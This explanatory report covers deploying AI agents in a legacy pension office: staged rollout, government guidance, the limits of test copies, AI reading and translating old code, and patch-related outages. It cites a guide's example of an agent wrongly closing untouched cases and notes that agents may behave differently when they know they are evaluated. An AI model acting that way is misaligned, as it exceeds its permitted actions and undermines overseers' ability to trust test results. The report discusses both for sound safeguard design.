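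An agent may cause harm even at the drafting stage. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of an agent that only drafts replies and routes cases. Some of those actions automatically mark a case as closed in the underlying ticketing system, and during a surge the agent starts closing cases that nobody has dealt with. The guide's remedy is to deny the agent any power to change a case's status, pause it automatically if it tries, and give staff a tested way to reopen cases.

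An agent is still subject to the rules when a clerk makes the final decision. Canada's binding directive covers systems that only assist an officer, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. Departments must complete an impact assessment before such a system goes live. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risks and 41 about ways to reduce them.

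Even a well-run stage will miss rare errors. In ten weeks at 400 letters a day, the agent would handle 20,000 letters. If a serious error occurred once in 10,000 letters, the office would have an 86% chance of seeing at least one in that time. If it occurred once in 100,000, the chance would be only 18%, even though that rate means about one serious error a year. The last stage is therefore limited to changes of address, with a daily cap, and excludes any case with a safety warning. Clerks continue to handle reductions in awards.

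The office may also stop partway. If drafting clears the backlog, the later stages would add risk for little gain. Under a strict reading of the joint guidance, the office should not go beyond the test copy, because the second stage already exposes real people's records. An office that goes further should record why it departed from that advice. It also needs to keep enough trained clerks to go back a stage, which the Canadian government failed to do before it launched Phoenix.

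### What a test copy can miss

A test copy reproduces only the behaviour its builders knew about. Someone who invents 5,000 pension records will include late letters, impossible dates and people with two private pensions. But unless they already know that claims from before 1998 record income monthly, they will not include a monthly figure. The agent can then pass every test and still fail when it handles a real claim from before 1998.

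The copy may also lack the systems that exchange data with the original. The live pension system might send a file to local councils each night and receive one from the tax authority. If the test copy doesn't send its file anywhere, testers won't see that an agent's unusual entry makes a council's program reject the whole batch. Staff may also have made emergency repairs to the live program without updating the copy.

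Some behaviour appears only on certain dates. A test in October will not cover the pension increase each April, when the system recalculates every award. Testers can move the clock on the test copy forward, but they have to know which dates matter.

The office can check the copy by replaying a past month of real transactions and comparing its payments with those the live system made. If they differ, the copy is wrong and the tests that relied on it are unreliable. Real records contain odd combinations that nobody would invent, but they are sensitive even without names. A claimant with a rare war pension and three addresses in one small town may be easy to identify, so the copy would need the same protection as the original.

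The joint guidance notes that agents may behave differently when they are being evaluated. An agent could tell it was being tested if the copy were full of obviously invented names and round numbers. This is another reason to compare the agent with clerks on real letters before it can change anything.

### Using AI to read or translate the old code

An agency can also use AI to work on the old program's code instead of on people's cases. The model gets a copy of the code, with no login to the live system and no personal records, and either explains it in plain words or rewrites it in a modern programming language. This is much closer to the low-risk work that the joint guidance allows, although the code may still contain old passwords or reveal security flaws.

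The explanations can save a lot of time. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that a tool Morgan Stanley built on OpenAI's models had reviewed nine million lines of old code that year and turned them into plain-English specifications. By the bank's own estimate, this saved 280,000 hours, or about one hour for every 32 lines. The estimate does not measure how accurate the specifications were.

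In a paper first released in late 2024, Colin Diggs and colleagues at the research organisation MITRE checked the accuracy of code comments written by AI models. The models wrote comments for a health records system in MUMPS, a language from the 1960s, and for programs in mainframe assembly language. Reviewers found the comments mostly accurate, complete and useful, though assembly was harder. None of the automatic scores the researchers tried closely matched the reviewers' judgement, so people still had to read the comments to find the bad ones.

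At the pension office, such a tool might find the rule about monthly figures, because the payment program contains it. It could not find a rule that only the clerks know, such as what a code in the corner of the screen means. Staff could test the tool's explanation of a rule by using it to calculate 100 past awards by hand and comparing the results with what the system paid.

The best measured results for rewriting code come from modern software. Celal Ziftci and colleagues at Google reported in 2025 on 39 migrations three developers did over a year. A language model generated 74% of the 595 code changes, and the developers estimated that the work took half as long as before. Google has extensive automatic tests and engineers who know the code, and many agencies have neither. Today's models are considerably better, including at COBOL, so the share of code a model can write is no longer the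 main obstacle.

The harder part is proving that the new program behaves like the old one. For example, COBOL cuts off extra decimal places unless the programmer specifies rounding, so £10.006 becomes £10.00, while a translated program that rounds would pay £10.01. If rounding added a penny to half of 2 million weekly payments, the office would spend an extra £10,000 a week.

The usual test is to run the old and new programs on the same records and compare every payment. If 99.99% of 2 million payments match, 200 still differ. Staff have to investigate each difference, and some will turn out to be mistakes in the old program. If a mistake has underpaid widows for 20 years, the office must decide whether to copy it into the new program or correct it, and correcting it may mean paying arrears. AI can generate test cases and look for the cause of a difference, but officials have to decide what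 the law requires.

A mathematical proof could, in principle, show that two programs give the same result for every input. It would need an exact description of both languages and of the data. Because it would cover only the programs, it wouldn't show that the overnight files still arrive in the right order or that clerks' workarounds still work. The office would therefore need to run both systems side by side for a while, including during at least one annual increase.

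### The November 2026 outages and hurried change

Old systems need changes even if an agency neither replaces them nor connects an agent. AI is finding security flaws faster, so agencies have less time to install the fixes. A run of failures in the United States in November 2026 drew attention to that pressure. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, give the explanations so far:

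| Date | What failed | Reported cause |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft email and office services | Partly a hidden defect in a network fix that Microsoft began installing in the summer |
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration network, which grounded flights for over four hours | A malfunction |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase payments | A software bug |
| 17 November | Apple's music, app and support services | An internal update |
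| 17 November | A classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA) | Patching, according to the director of national intelligence |

The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were connected or that a cyberattack had caused them. The NSA said its network went down during scheduled maintenance. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that agencies had been patching flaws that AI had helped to find in PHP, a language many websites use. He said that some systems did "not come back up", and that this was what happened at the NSA.

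The NSA case is therefore reasonable evidence that an urgent repair can take down an important system, but the other outages are much weaker evidence. McAfee (2026), in *Cyber expert's ominous 'world is ending' answer on outages spooks Washington*, passes on a report from three anonymous sources that bank executives and the NSA blamed the outages on repairs to flaws found by AI. Microsoft, however, said its outage did not stem from AI or agents, and has not explained the purpose of its summer network fix.

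In *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026), former security officials say that pressure to fix flaws quickly can increase the risk of downtime if staff are not careful. But waiting leaves the system open to attack. Suppose a flaw in a benefits system carries a 1% chance of a successful attack for each day it stays open. An untested patch has a 5% chance of causing an outage, and three days of testing would reduce that to 1%. Testing lowers the chance of an outage by 4 percentage points but adds about a 3% chance of an attack, so patching at once is better if an attack would do more than about 1.3 times as much harm as an outage. If the system is not reachable from the internet and the daily risk is only 0.1%, an attack would have to be more than about 13 times as harmful to justify skipping the tests.

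Patching immediately and waiting to test the patch are both worse options when the system is old. The test copy may be unreliable, which weakens the case for waiting, and few people may know how to restart the system, which would prolong an outage. Before an urgent patch, the pension office should at least have a recent backup, a tested way to remove the patch, and someone on duty who has restarted the system before.

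The office should also keep its agent at its current stage until the patched system has been through a few overnight runs. If the agent gained permission to change records in the same week as an emergency patch and awards then went wrong, staff would have two possible causes to investigate. Even a few weeks without errors would not rule out the patch as a cause of later problems, since the defect in Microsoft's summer fix did not bring down its services until November.
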